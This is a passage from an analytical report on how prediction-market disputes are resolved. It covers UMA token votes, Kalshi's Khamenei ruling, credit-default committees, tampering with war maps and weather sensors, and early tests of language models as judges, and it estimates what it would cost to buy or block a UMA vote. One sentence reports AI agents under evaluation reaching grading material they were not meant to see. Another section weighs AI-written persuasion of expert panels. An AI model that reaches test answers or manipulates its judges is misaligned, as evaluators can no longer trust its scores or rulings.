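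### Polymarket's growing influence on the vote

Voters now tend to follow Polymarket's clarifications, which may be a more important change. Devor describes a bet on whether Donald Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had spoken to Xi about the war in Iran, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation that month. On the evening of 29 March, the price of Yes rose as high as 96.5 cents without any fresh news, after a voter with roughly 10% of the vote said on Discord that they were voting Yes.

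Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken in March. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved as No. Two of the people who voted No had bets on No.

The price had moved from near-certainty to the opposite while the evidence stayed the same. The 96.5-cent price was a forecast of the vote rather than the chance that Trump and Xi had talked. In the licence market, a large voter could announce at the start how she would interpret "serious", which could move both prices before the government decided.

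Clarifications can stop a bad vote, and they might have prevented the minerals ruling if voters had followed them at the time. They can also change a bet after people have placed it, as with Strategy. PolymarketGuide's *Developing an Oracle Philosophy* argues that traders used to ask what UMA would decide and now have to ask whether Polymarket will clarify at all. It adds that UMA had built a record of past judgments, while Polymarket decided market by market with no public archive. Polymarket now publishes clarifications on the blockchain, and the software OpenZeppelin reviewed in July 2026 keeps a permanent history of them. This makes inconsistent decisions easier to spot, but Polymarket still doesn't have to follow its own precedents.

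Larger reforms have stalled. Polymarket and Risk Labs had been working with Eigen Labs to improve or replace the voting system, but Cross cites Bloomberg's report that the project is "on pause". Polymarket also plans its own token, POLY, which might replace UMA in disputes, according to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*. If POLY votes are also weighted by token holdings, traders could still buy influence over their own bets. Polymarket's newer US platform doesn't use UMA.

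A lawsuit filed in July 2026 alleges that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

### If a policy had depended on the ruling

These were all prediction markets, and no government had promised to act on their prices. People who voted for the outcome they had bet on stood to win at most the money in the market. We don't know how the system would cope with someone who wanted a particular law, but the amounts involved aren't encouraging.

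In May 2026 all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million. Buying 65% of them, enough to decide any vote, would cost about $30 million at that price. The purchases themselves would push the price up, perhaps a long way. But a laboratory that stood to gain $100 million from a false incident count could pay three times the May price and still profit, even if the tokens were worthless afterwards. By Liu and colleagues' formula, voters would need about $154 million at stake to make such an attack unprofitable, more than three times the value of all UMA tokens. UMA also has no way to confiscate that stake from the winning side.

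Blocking a ruling would be cheaper because it takes just over 35% of the stake. Buying 35% of all the tokens would cost about $16 million at the May price. OpenZeppelin notes that the new software sets no limit on how long a question can stay unresolved. A laboratory could therefore credibly threaten the kind of delay that lowers a contract's price.

We can also learn little from these disputes about how token holders vote when evidence is hidden. Voters could look up Zelensky's photographs and Strategy's filing in minutes. But they have no power to demand a laboratory's records, so even honest voters would have to guess on many AI questions.

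In an emergency, UMA can bypass its normal vote, and Polymarket's new software lets the company's administrators resolve a market directly. These powers would probably be the best defence against a laboratory that had bought the vote. But traders would then have to rely on the company's honesty, which the vote was supposed to make unnecessary.

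## Institutional records: company committees and expert panels

Kalshi openly asks traders for that kind of trust, because it rules on its own markets. In early 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both took bets on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would lose power. American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February, so Kalshi itself and a group of token holders for Polymarket had to judge bets on the same event.

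### One death, two contracts

Polymarket's contract paid $1 if Khamenei was "removed from power for any length of time" by 11:59 pm Eastern time on 28 February, according to the text in Struct's *khamenei out as supreme leader of iran by february 28*. Resignation, detention or any other loss of his position would count. The main source for resolving the contract was "a consensus of credible reporting".

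Kalshi's contract "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" made an exception for death. *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*, a newsletter article, quotes the rule that if he left office solely because he died, traders would get the last price before his death instead of $1 or nothing. US exchanges aren't supposed to offer bets on death, and Kalshi said it wrote the rule to stop people profiting from someone's death.

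The exception changes what the price means. Suppose traders saw a 50% chance that Khamenei would die before the deadline and a 1% chance that he would leave office alive. The contract pays $1 if he leaves alive, nothing if he stays, and its own price, P, if he dies. So P = 0.01 + 0.50 × P, which makes the price 2 cents. The clause works much like the refund in a conditional contract, because traders can ignore the cases in which he dies.

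Kalshi's last price before the strikes was 2 cents, and Polymarket's was 1 cent on the Friday night. The newsletter cites both as evidence that the markets failed to predict his exit. That is fair for Polymarket, where his death counted as an exit. On Kalshi, traders who had read the rules could have thought his death quite likely and still paid only 2 cents.

### Kalshi's quick ruling

The first strike came at 1:14 am Eastern time. Kalshi kept featuring the market on its site and app that day as reports of Khamenei's death spread. It clarified the rules twice and paused trading in the afternoon. That evening its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, announced the settlement and set the cut-off at the time of the first strike.

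Someone who bought 1,000 contracts at 2 cents before the strikes got the $20 back. Polymarket's wording would have entitled them to $1,000. Someone who bought 1,000 contracts at 60 cents that afternoon got $20 from the settlement, and Kalshi reimbursed the other $580. Kalshi also refunded everyone's fees. Breen, in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, notes that the contract didn't require Kalshi to cover these losses. Unlike token holders, who can only pick an answer, a company can also spend its own money to make up for a confusing contract.

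Some traders were dissatisfied and posted receipts that they said showed losses. Domer, the professional trader who criticised UMA's voting pool, said Kalshi should have paused the market sooner and reversed every trade made after the attack.

On 5 March, traders brought a class action against Kalshi in federal court, with $54 million at issue, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*. They accuse Kalshi of fraud, alleging that it relied on an exception it hadn't properly disclosed (Perera, 2026, *Kalshi Is Sued Over 'Death Carveout' For Khamenei Trades*). Mansour had told complaining traders on 1 March that the exception had been in the published rules from the start, and Breen found it in the contract terms Kalshi had filed with its regulator.

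Kalshi seems to have applied its rules correctly. The stronger complaint is about the title and the promotion, since anyone who saw "out as Supreme Leader?" on the front page could easily think a dead leader counted as out. A government that published the price of such a contract could mislead the public in the same way.

### Polymarket's wait

The newsletter reported that Polymarket had already resolved its market as Yes. But Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported that the platform still hadn't paid either side as of 3 March. Traders had wagered more than $115 million since mid-January.

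By then nobody doubted that Khamenei was dead, but according to Breen, traders were arguing over whether the reports published on 28 February amounted to a consensus before the deadline. Polymarket's text required Khamenei to lose power by the deadline and named credible reporting as the way to establish that. Many outlets confirmed the death that Saturday, so traders who had bet on Yes had the better argument whether the deadline applied to the event or to the reporting. Strategy's sale of bitcoin later caused the same confusion between the date of an event and the date of the evidence.

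Kalshi was much faster, but markets on two other platforms suggest that the adjudicator wasn't the main reason. PredictIt's market on whether Khamenei would leave office by 1 May resolved as Yes, and Gemini's markets on whether he would remain in office until the end of March or later resolved as No. Breen reports no comparable dispute on either platform. Both counted death as leaving office, and neither had a deadline on the day he died. Kalshi and Polymarket would probably have avoided more trouble by drafting their terms better than by having a better adjudicator.

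### Who sends a case to Kalshi's committee?

On 2 March, Kalshi filed a change to its rulebook that applies the death exception to any contract mainly about one person. Kalshi can now stop trading in such a contract if it reasonably believes that the person has died or is about to die. If the last price before the death isn't a fair value, Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee can set a different price.

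The committee has a lot of discretion once it gets a case. If a million contracts were outstanding, a decision to value each at 10 cents instead of 2 would move $80,000 from one side to the other. But under the Khamenei contract, the committee would have ruled only if the last price was missing or illogical, or if Kalshi decided "at its sole discretion" that the price was unfair. Kalshi largely controls which cases reach the committee, which makes the committee a weak check on the company.

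Kalshi collects fees whoever wins, so it has less reason to favour one side than a UMA voter with a bet on the answer. But in an AI policy market, Kalshi could face pressure even without a bet, because the US government regulates it and might want the incident count to show that its own policy had worked.

### What US regulators ask for

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates exchanges like Kalshi, spent much of 2026 rewriting its rules on prediction markets. In a March advisory quoted by InGame, its staff told exchanges to name the data source for each contract and assess its "reliability, objectivity, and manipulation resistance". The law firm ZwillGen says the staff strongly encouraged official sources over a consensus of sources not named in advance. Polymarket's Khamenei contract relied on that kind of consensus.

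Another law firm, Willkie, notes that the staff saw more risk of manipulation in sports contracts when one person or a small group controls the outcome. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that the CFTC gave a similar warning in September about bets on whether someone will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event. Many AI contracts have this problem. For example, one chief executive can decide whether a laboratory announces a pause, and she can choose her words after looking at the market.

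The CFTC's June proposal (Federal Register, 2026) dealt with contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal acts. When reviewing one, the agency would consider whether the settlement criteria were clear, objective and publicly verifiable, and whether the exchange had a suitable way to resolve disputes. The agency thought bets on war were especially hard to settle because reliable information is scarce during the fighting.

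Abaluck's GPT-7 contract would probably fail this review, because a biological attack is a crime and the proposal considers bets on specific crimes very likely to be against the public interest. The licence contract has a better chance, because the proposal is more lenient towards bets on general crime rates over long periods, and a two-year count of AI incidents looks similar. But with a limit of 50, one careless company could cause enough incidents to change the result, which can't happen with a national crime rate.

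Bets on whether a government will adopt an AI law should be easier to list. The proposal cites bets on whether a bill will pass as an example of contracts that help businesses manage a risk they can't otherwise insure against.

The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December. Under the rule, a contract "involves" one of the listed activities only if an event in that activity determines the payout, according to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. Even then, the agency has to review whether the contract is against the public interest before banning it. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, according to Sieroty (2026), in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*. Kalshi's lawyer quotes the rule as favourable to sports contracts with "objective and verifiable settlement criteria".

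These standards would have improved several of the contracts that ended in disputes, but they mostly concern wording, data and procedure, and an exchange can still judge its own markets. A rule from November may do more to expose conflicts of interest. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that from 29 January 2027, exchanges will report event contracts under the same system as futures and will have to collect data on traders' identities. Investigators could then check whether a committee member had placed a bet, whereas journalists have had to guess from blockchain records whether UMA's voters had done so.

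### Fifteen firms that judge defaults

Credit markets have used panels of firms with a stake in the outcome to rule on defaults since 2009. In a credit default swap, the buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named company or country defaults. It can be hard to tell whether a borrower has defaulted under the contract's terms, particularly if it has persuaded its lenders to accept less than they are owed. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body, therefore set up regional Determinations Committees, whose rulings apply to swaps across the market.

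A full committee has 15 voting members: ten dealers (mostly large banks that trade swaps with clients) and five investment firms. They are on the committee because they trade a lot of swaps, so they may well hold some on the borrower they are judging, and they can still vote if they do.

Each firm has one vote, and a ruling on a default needs 80% of the votes, or 12 out of 15. If neither answer gets that many, the case goes to three outside reviewers, who hear arguments for both. Two reviewers can decide the case either way if the leading answer has nine votes or fewer, but all three must agree to overturn an answer with ten or eleven.

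Suppose someone wants a false ruling and everybody she doesn't control votes for the truth. She would need one of these combinations:

| Firms she controls | Outside reviewers she also needs |
|---|---|
| 12 or more | None |
| 10 or 11 | 1 |
| 6 to 9 | 2 |
| 4 or 5 | 3 |

She can't buy extra votes as she could with UMA tokens. Blocking a true ruling is also less useful. Four firms can block a Determinations Committee ruling, but the case then goes to people outside the committee, whereas a blocked UMA question goes back to the same voters.

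### Greece and Credit Suisse

The best-known dispute concerned Greece, whose government asked private investors in early 2012 to exchange their bonds for new ones worth much less. European officials had long wanted the exchange to count as voluntary so that it wouldn't trigger the swaps. On 1 March the European committee ruled unanimously that no default had occurred yet. The ruling made people who had bought swaps as insurance fear that Greece could cut its debts by more than half and the sellers would owe them nothing.

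Greece then used a new law to force the exchange on investors who had refused it. On 9 March the same committee ruled, again unanimously, that this did trigger the swaps. An auction later set a price of 21.5 cents on the dollar, based mainly on the new bonds investors had received in the exchange, so sellers of the swaps had to pay 78.5 cents for each dollar of cover. Both rulings fit the contract, which covered a restructuring only if it bound every bondholder, because Greece didn't impose one until after the first ruling. The second ruling also went against the officials' wishes, but the committee made it only once the facts had become much clearer.

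In March 2023 the Swiss authorities wiped out about $17 billion of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds when UBS took over the bank. Some investors had bought swaps on the bank's subordinated debt, which ranks behind ordinary bonds, and argued that the write-down should trigger a payout. The committee disagreed because the bonds ranked even lower than the debt the swaps covered. As with Kalshi's death exception, people who expected a payout based on the headlines lost because of the contract's definitions.

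Neither case shows whether the firms voted in their own interest. The committees publish each firm's vote but not what it stood to gain, so outsiders can't easily test for bias. A unanimous vote doesn't prove honesty either, since all 15 firms could have wanted the same answer. Dealers have somewhat less incentive to vote for their own gain because they both buy and sell swaps. A bank that has sold $10 billion of cover and bought $9.9 billion has only $100 million at risk.

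ISDA has since tried to reduce its role. A separate company took over as the committees' secretary in 2018. Firms had also become less willing to serve, and some committees no longer filled all their seats. A 2024 review by the law firm Linklaters recommended adding independent members and creating a separate body to oversee the committees' rules. These changes would make the system, which had relied mainly on trading firms for 15 years, more like an ordinary expert panel.

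### The panel on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft came close to creating such a panel for AI. In October 2025 they announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any OpenAI claim to have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the companies' earlier arrangement, OpenAI's own board would have decided when the company had achieved AGI.

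A lot of money depended on the panel's ruling. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. So OpenAI stood to gain from early verification, and Microsoft from a delay.

The October announcement didn't specify who would appoint the panel, how many members it would have or what test they would apply. The wording of OpenAI's charter is also open to dispute. Suppose a model does all desk work better than people do but can't repair a roof or look after a patient. Whether it outperforms humans at "most" valuable work could depend on whether the panel counts jobs, hours or wages.

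The companies changed their agreement again in April 2026, and the payments now run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. The panel lost its most valuable decision before making any rulings, and it is unclear whether it still has another role. The companies may have had several reasons for the change, but a fixed date is far easier to apply than a definition of AGI. Few AI policies have such a convenient substitute. For example, a government can't use a date to determine whether a licence reduced serious incidents.

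### Choosing the judges

Suppose a government uses a panel of five to count serious incidents for the licence market. If ministers choose all five, they can pick people who will make their policy look successful. If ministers choose two, the laboratories choose two and those four choose a chair, the chair will often have the deciding vote, so both sides would concentrate on getting a friendly chair. Drawing members at random from a longer list, similar to Abramowicz's proposal, would make it harder to secure a favourable panel, although whoever wrote the list could still favour one side.

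Conflicts of interest would be harder to manage than in credit markets. Many people who understand advanced AI systems work for a laboratory, own shares in one or might want a job there. Excluding them all would leave a small, less knowledgeable panel. The Determinations Committees accept conflicts and rely on the 80% rule, which helps because some firms gain from a default and others lose. If most AI experts have ties to the industry, they have similar interests, and agreement among 12 of 15 members would be much less reassuring.

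Lobbying needn't involve money. Greece's creditors and European officials made their wishes public, and the committee's members had to keep doing business with them. An AI expert might similarly worry about losing access to a laboratory's models after a ruling it disliked. Long fixed terms and a legal right to the laboratory's data would reduce that worry.

Delay is also a risk, since a panel can always ask for more evidence. A contract could set a 90-day deadline and fall back on the incident register's own count if the panel misses it, provided that the laboratories couldn't influence that count more easily than they could influence the panel. Paying both sides 50 cents instead would be a mistake, because whoever expected to lose would gain 50 cents per contract by stalling.

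### Could an AI talk a panel round?

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A laboratory could use such a system to write its submissions to a panel, and would probably have better models than the panel's staff.

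The result doesn't transfer directly to expert panels. A person deciding whether to donate usually hears one appeal and doesn't have to justify her choice. Panel members would hear from both sides, check documents, argue with each other and publish reasons. They would also know that the laboratory wanted something from them. These differences should reduce the effect, but no experiment has shown by how much, and expertise may offer less protection when the evidence is technical and ambiguous.

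Even a moderate effect could matter. Suppose each of the five members independently has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a low incident count. A majority will be wrong about 1% of the time. If a persuasive submission raises each member's chance to 30%, the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time. If the same argument tends to fool everyone at once, the figure rises towards 30%, so adding members doesn't help much.

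In the licence example, a 22% chance of a false low count without a licence was enough to cancel the licence's advantage. To reach that 22%, the laboratory would have to raise each member's chance of error to about 34% if the members erred independently. Traders would also have to expect this interference only without a licence, perhaps because a licence would give inspectors the records they needed to rebut the laboratory.

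The most practical defence is to have someone competent argue the other side, as happens when a Determinations Committee sends a case to outside reviewers. That person should have access to equally good AI. The panel could also ban private conversations with the parties and publish every submission, so that outsiders could look for misleading claims before the ruling.

### Reasons, appeals and responsibility

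Unlike a vote tally, a panel's written decision can explain how the panel read the contract. If a panel publishes a decision that an AI agent's campaign against a software maintainer was a serious incident, traders in the next market will know how it is likely to treat a similar case, so later prices will reflect less doubt about how the panel will rule. Published decisions also make inconsistency easier to catch, because a panel that excludes the same kind of incident a year later has to explain what was different.

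Giving reasons also makes a decision easier to review on appeal. A court or second panel can check whether the first panel ignored evidence or misread a definition, without repeating the whole investigation. Kalshi's traders at least had a company they could sue and a written rule to argue about, whereas Polymarket's traders would have had trouble even identifying the people who voted on their contract.

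But appeals delay payment, which can distort prices before the government chooses a policy. To limit this, the market could pay traders after the first ruling, and a public fund could compensate those who win on appeal. The government would then pay for wrong rulings, which would give it a reason to appoint a careful panel but also a reason to resist appeals, so a court should run them.

Personal responsibility is harder to get right. A named member can lose her reputation or her post, and a prosecutor can charge her if she takes a bribe. But if she can also be sued over every honest mistake, few people will want the job, and the Determinations Committees have already had trouble keeping members who were free to trade. Most countries protect judges from lawsuits over their rulings but make bribery a crime. An AI panel would probably need the same protection, and enough pay that its members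 don't depend on the laboratories for their next job.

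## Case reports: interference with the facts a judge relies on

Even a well-paid panel that nobody can bribe will rule wrongly if someone has changed the evidence it reads. This may already have happened with bets on a war map and on the weather in Paris, and in a third case gamblers threatened a journalist to try to make it happen. In all three cases, much more is suspected than has been proved.

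### A red patch on a map

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine that Polymarket uses to settle bets on the war. One bet was on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by 15 November 2025. According to the rules in Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, the contract paid $1 if any part of one road junction appeared in red on ISW's map by the end of that day, even if Russia lost the junction later.

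Hardly anyone expected this. Some traders stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, so they had paid about 0.3 cents per contract. Then the junction turned red on the map and Polymarket paid the winners. By the next morning the red patch was gone. Responsible Statecraft says people put $1.3 million into the Myrnohrad market. The contract for 15 November had only $289,000 of trading, so the larger figure probably includes other deadlines.

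ISW (2025) confirmed that someone had changed the map without authorisation on the night of 15–16 November, and apologised. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the false advance before 10:48 UTC on the 15th, several hours earlier than ISW does. On 18 November ISW removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW hasn't confirmed this. The timing is suspicious, but no public evidence shows that whoever made the edit had placed a bet or taken money from someone who had.

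The contract excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map", which arguably covered the edit. But Polymarket had paid out before ISW disowned the edit, so the exclusion didn't help the traders who lost.

### A missile outside Beit Shemesh

On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, a city near Jerusalem. Polymarket had a bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles didn't count, even if their debris caused damage, so the outcome depended on whether the explosion came from a missile that had got through or from fragments of an intercepted one.

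In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) describes how strangers asked him to change his report to say that only fragments had fallen. Somebody circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to make the change. Then a man calling himself Haim wrote that if Fabian made him lose $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you". Fabian left the report as it was, went to the police and published the messages.

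The threats are well documented, since reporters for the Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) saw messages from Haim. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. Haim's identity isn't public, and there is no public proof that he had $900,000 at risk. Fabian seems to have been right about the missile. Particle.news' *Prediction Market Bettors Threatened Israeli Reporter Over Iran Strike Story* says the Israeli military later confirmed that it was not intercepted.

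By the Post's count, about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and traders bet another $7 million while UMA's token holders argued about the answer. On those figures, the amount riding on Fabian's report grew about 36-fold after he published it. Fabian himself gives a total of more than $14 million. Anyone who judged that day how much protection the source needed would have badly underestimated it.

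Under the rules, No would win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours. But traders were still waiting for their money, according to a news report that Gambling Update (2026) reposted on 18 March.

### A warm evening in Paris

Polymarket also takes bets on the highest temperature in Paris each day. In early April 2026 it settled these bets using readings from a station at Charles de Gaulle Airport run by Météo-France, the national weather service. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April the readings suddenly jumped by 4°C and 5°C, and each jump set the day's high. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that people bet roughly $1.4 million on the two days combined, and that each day drew more than twice the usual amount.

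*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports a $14,000 win on the first day. On the second day, one trader made $21,398 in profit on a $119 bet, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

There is good evidence that someone tampered with the station. Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police, and told DL News that it was relying on physical findings about an instrument as well as the data. Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, found that no other station in the area had recorded the second spike. The evidence about who did it is much weaker. Bubblemaps found that the winning bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and the trader later deleted the account, but a lucky gambler facing accusations might delete their account too.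 In late April the police were still investigating, and nobody had confirmed the cause.

The winners kept their money. On 19 April Polymarket switched to a station at another airport, Le Bourget, but the bet still depended on a single station.

### Cheaper than bribing the judge

Nobody in these cases needed to corrupt UMA's voters. The larger stakes that Liu and colleagues recommend wouldn't have helped, because an honest voter who checked ISW's map on the night of the edit could have seen a red junction and voted Yes. A larger stake might have made her follow the map more carefully. Controlling UMA's vote would have cost about $30 million in May 2026, whereas Haim tried to get the result he wanted by frightening one reporter.

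The sources also hadn't agreed to settle bets. ISW said it "emphatically" did not consent, and its *Fair Use and Attribution Policy* (2026) now forbids using its maps for "speculative markets". Polymarket kept using them. The rules in Polymarket's *Will Russia enter Preobrazhenka by* (2026), a bet that opened in September, name ISW's map as the primary source and a map called DeepState as the fallback. DeepState's makers have objected too, as the title of Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) indicates. Meduza counted almost $100 million at stake on the war in mid-November 2025.

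ISW and Météo-France have reputations to lose, but they post no bond, and their security budgets don't grow when more people bet. A source may also see little reason to resist. Fabian told the Post he had wondered, "Do I just change it? Because it doesn't really matter". He decided against it partly because he thought the gamblers would come back with more demands. Another reporter might have agreed to change one word in a minor story.

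We don't know how often this happens, because a source that quietly gives in doesn't make the news. Traders also suspect that ISW's map showed a false advance in the city of Kupiansk in October 2025. Rival maps didn't show the advance, but that is weak evidence because maps of a battlefield often disagree.

### Who would report the incidents?

A government running the licence market could at least get the consent of the office that keeps the incident register and pay for its security, but the office can count only the incidents that other people report.

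| Who | Part in the count | What they gain from a low count |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that use AI, such as hospitals and banks | Often notice the harm first | Fewer lawsuits and less embarrassment |
| Laboratories | Investigate and report incidents involving their models | Fewer inquiries and a better argument against stricter rules |
| The regulator's office | Merges duplicates and decides which cases are serious | Evidence that its policy worked, though a high count might bring a larger budget |
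| Journalists and volunteers | Supply public incident databases | Usually nothing, but some depend on laboratories for access |

Most of these people would prefer a low count even if they had never heard of the market. In principle, a laboratory that opposed the licence might want a high count after the government adopted it, to make the policy look like a failure. But each incident it reported would also reflect badly on the laboratory, so it would rather other companies did the reporting.

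A very small decision could settle the market. Suppose the register stands at 49, and a support manager at a laboratory has to decide whether a customer's complaint describes a serious incident. With a million contracts outstanding, her answer determines who gets $1 million, and she may not know the bets exist.

Unreported incidents would be harder to detect than the false readings in Paris. Meteorologists could compare the spike with readings from other stations, but if nobody reports an incident, there may be nothing to compare. Ruben Hallali, one of the people who alerted Météo-France, says he noticed quickly because his firm certifies insurance that pays out based on the affected station's readings. An incident register would be safer if insurers relied on it too, because they would have their own reasons to check it.

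If a government instead uses a benchmark score as the outcome metric, the AI system being measured can affect that score. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached grading material they weren't meant to see.

### Using more than one source

If the Paris bets had used the median of three stations, a false reading at one could not have moved the result outside the range of the other two. Using the median would have almost no drawback, because all three stations measure the same thing in the same way.

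Combining incident databases makes the contract less clear, because the average of the AI Incident Database's total and the OECD monitor's wouldn't correspond to anything a trader could check. The two may not be independent either, since an incident that never reaches the press would probably be missing from both. One of the people pressing Fabian complained that an Indian news site was already quoting his report. An adjudicator looking for "a consensus of credible reporting" could easily have counted Fabian and the site as two sources, even though the site was repeating his report.

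A second source that doesn't depend on the laboratories, such as hospital records or insurance claims, would be better for the licence market. These would miss many kinds of incident, but the adjudicator could investigate where they differed widely from the register.

### Averages and waiting

Averaging works well against brief interference. Polymarket used to settle its short-term bets on bitcoin's price using the price at a single moment. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* found that after Polymarket launched a five-minute version, trading in bitcoin itself surged at settlement time and the price then reversed. The unusual trading largely disappeared in 15-minute contracts, according to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026).

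Carter (2026) reports in *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* that Polymarket began using average prices to resolve bets on seven cryptocurrencies in August 2026. The blogger casatrick (2026) says that the averages cover only 30 to 60 seconds and calls the manipulation problem half-solved. Pushing the price up by $100 for five seconds moves a 60-second average by about $8, but holding it there for the full minute still moves the average by $100.

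A daily high is vulnerable to interference because one false reading can change it. A 5°C error lasting half an hour would raise a 24-hour average by only about 0.1°C. But people would then be betting on a different quantity, and some of them may care about the high. Averaging would also do little for the licence market, because a laboratory can under-report for the whole two years. If it leaves out a tenth of its incidents every month, its average falls by a tenth.

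Waiting for final data might have prevented the false payment on Myrnohrad. ISW now puts a notice on its map while staff are editing it and another when the day's changes are final, so a contract could wait for the second notice. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes a similar problem with an earthquake bet, in which someone proposed an answer soon after the first official reading. For the licence market, three months of checking would lower the value of a 65-cent contract by only about 0.6 cents at 4% interest.

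But waiting also gives people time to put pressure on the source, as it did in Fabian's case. The operator could stop trading when the two years end, so nobody can place new bets while the office finishes its count. Traders who needed their money early couldn't sell, but the government would lose very little, because it chose the policy two years before and no longer needs the price.

The office could also avoid publishing a running total, so that nobody outside it would know which report was the 50th. It should still publish a description of each incident promptly, since other companies need to hear about dangerous failures, but it could wait until the end of the two years to announce which ones counted as serious. Traders would have less information in the meantime, and a corrupt official would still know the total.

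### Audits and penalties

Auditors can look for incidents that a laboratory hasn't reported. Suppose its files contain 1,000 complaints, five of which describe serious incidents that it has hidden. Auditors who read 200 complaints at random have about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the five. If they read 500, the chance is about 97%. The audit could add months of skilled work before anyone gets paid, and it works only if the laboratory recorded the complaints and the auditors have a legal right to see them.

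The penalty then has to be large enough to make hiding incidents unprofitable. If hiding the five incidents is worth $100 million to the laboratory and it has a 67% chance of getting caught, the fine has to be about $150 million. California's SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation, so fines on that scale for five unreported incidents would be far too small. But very large fines might lead laboratories to report every trivial failure to be safe, and the office would then have to decide which of several thousand reports were serious.

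Threatening a reporter or tampering with a weather station is already a crime, but the police have to find out who did it. That is difficult when traders are anonymous, so a government should require identification from everyone who bets in its market.

A regulator can also block the bets. Mamudi (2026) reports in *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* that France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July 2026. Blocking protects a source whose owner never wanted it used to settle bets, but it doesn't help a government that wants to base its AI policy on the prices.

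## Tests of language models as judges

A language model is attractive as a judge because gamblers can't frighten it, as they tried to frighten Fabian, or bribe it with a share of their winnings. But it would rely on the same maps, weather readings and incident reports as everyone else, so it could still make mistakes, and someone could still mislead it.

### Choosing the judge before the betting starts

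In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes that whoever creates a market should choose its judge. The creator would name an exact version of a language model, the prompt it will receive and the sources it can use, then record these choices on a blockchain so that nobody can change them. Traders could read them before betting. When the contract ended, someone would run the model with the stored prompt, and its answer would decide who got paid.

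One of Hall's examples is a bet on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders disagreed about whether the contract should follow official information or credible reporting. If a fixed model had been the judge, they could have run the prompt on an invented disputed election to see which source it followed.

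Hall also points out that a model has no bets and owns no UMA tokens. UMA's experimental AI also costs only about half a cent per ruling, according to Kota (2026) in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*.

The publisher, a16z crypto, has a financial interest in the idea. It invests in blockchain companies, and The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) reports that it led two funding rounds for Gensyn, which runs markets that AI models settle. Hall works with the firm's research lab and advises technology companies.

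Hall accepts that models make mistakes, but argues that a judge "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable". Predictability may be enough for traders, who can adjust their prices for a known bias, but it isn't enough for a government that uses those prices to choose a policy, because a predictable bias can still count against one option. For example, a model that counted only incidents described in writing would make a licence requiring written reports look worse.

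### Trials by Chainlink and UMA

Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains, already settles bets on asset prices automatically, including some on Polymarket. It uses data feeds for this, so it needs no language model (Chainlink, *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets*). For questions that require reading, its researchers tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, all from markets with over $100,000 of trading (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025, *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*). Their system rewrote each question to make the dates explicit, collected web pages and answered from them.

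GPT-4o was right 89.3% of the time overall, 99.7% on sports questions and 84.3% on political ones. It had trouble putting events in order and counting them over time, for example when asked how often Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin in a month. Counting incidents over two years would require a lot of both. Kota adds that the test didn't exclude answers GPT-4o might have memorised, and that heavily traded markets get unusually good press coverage.

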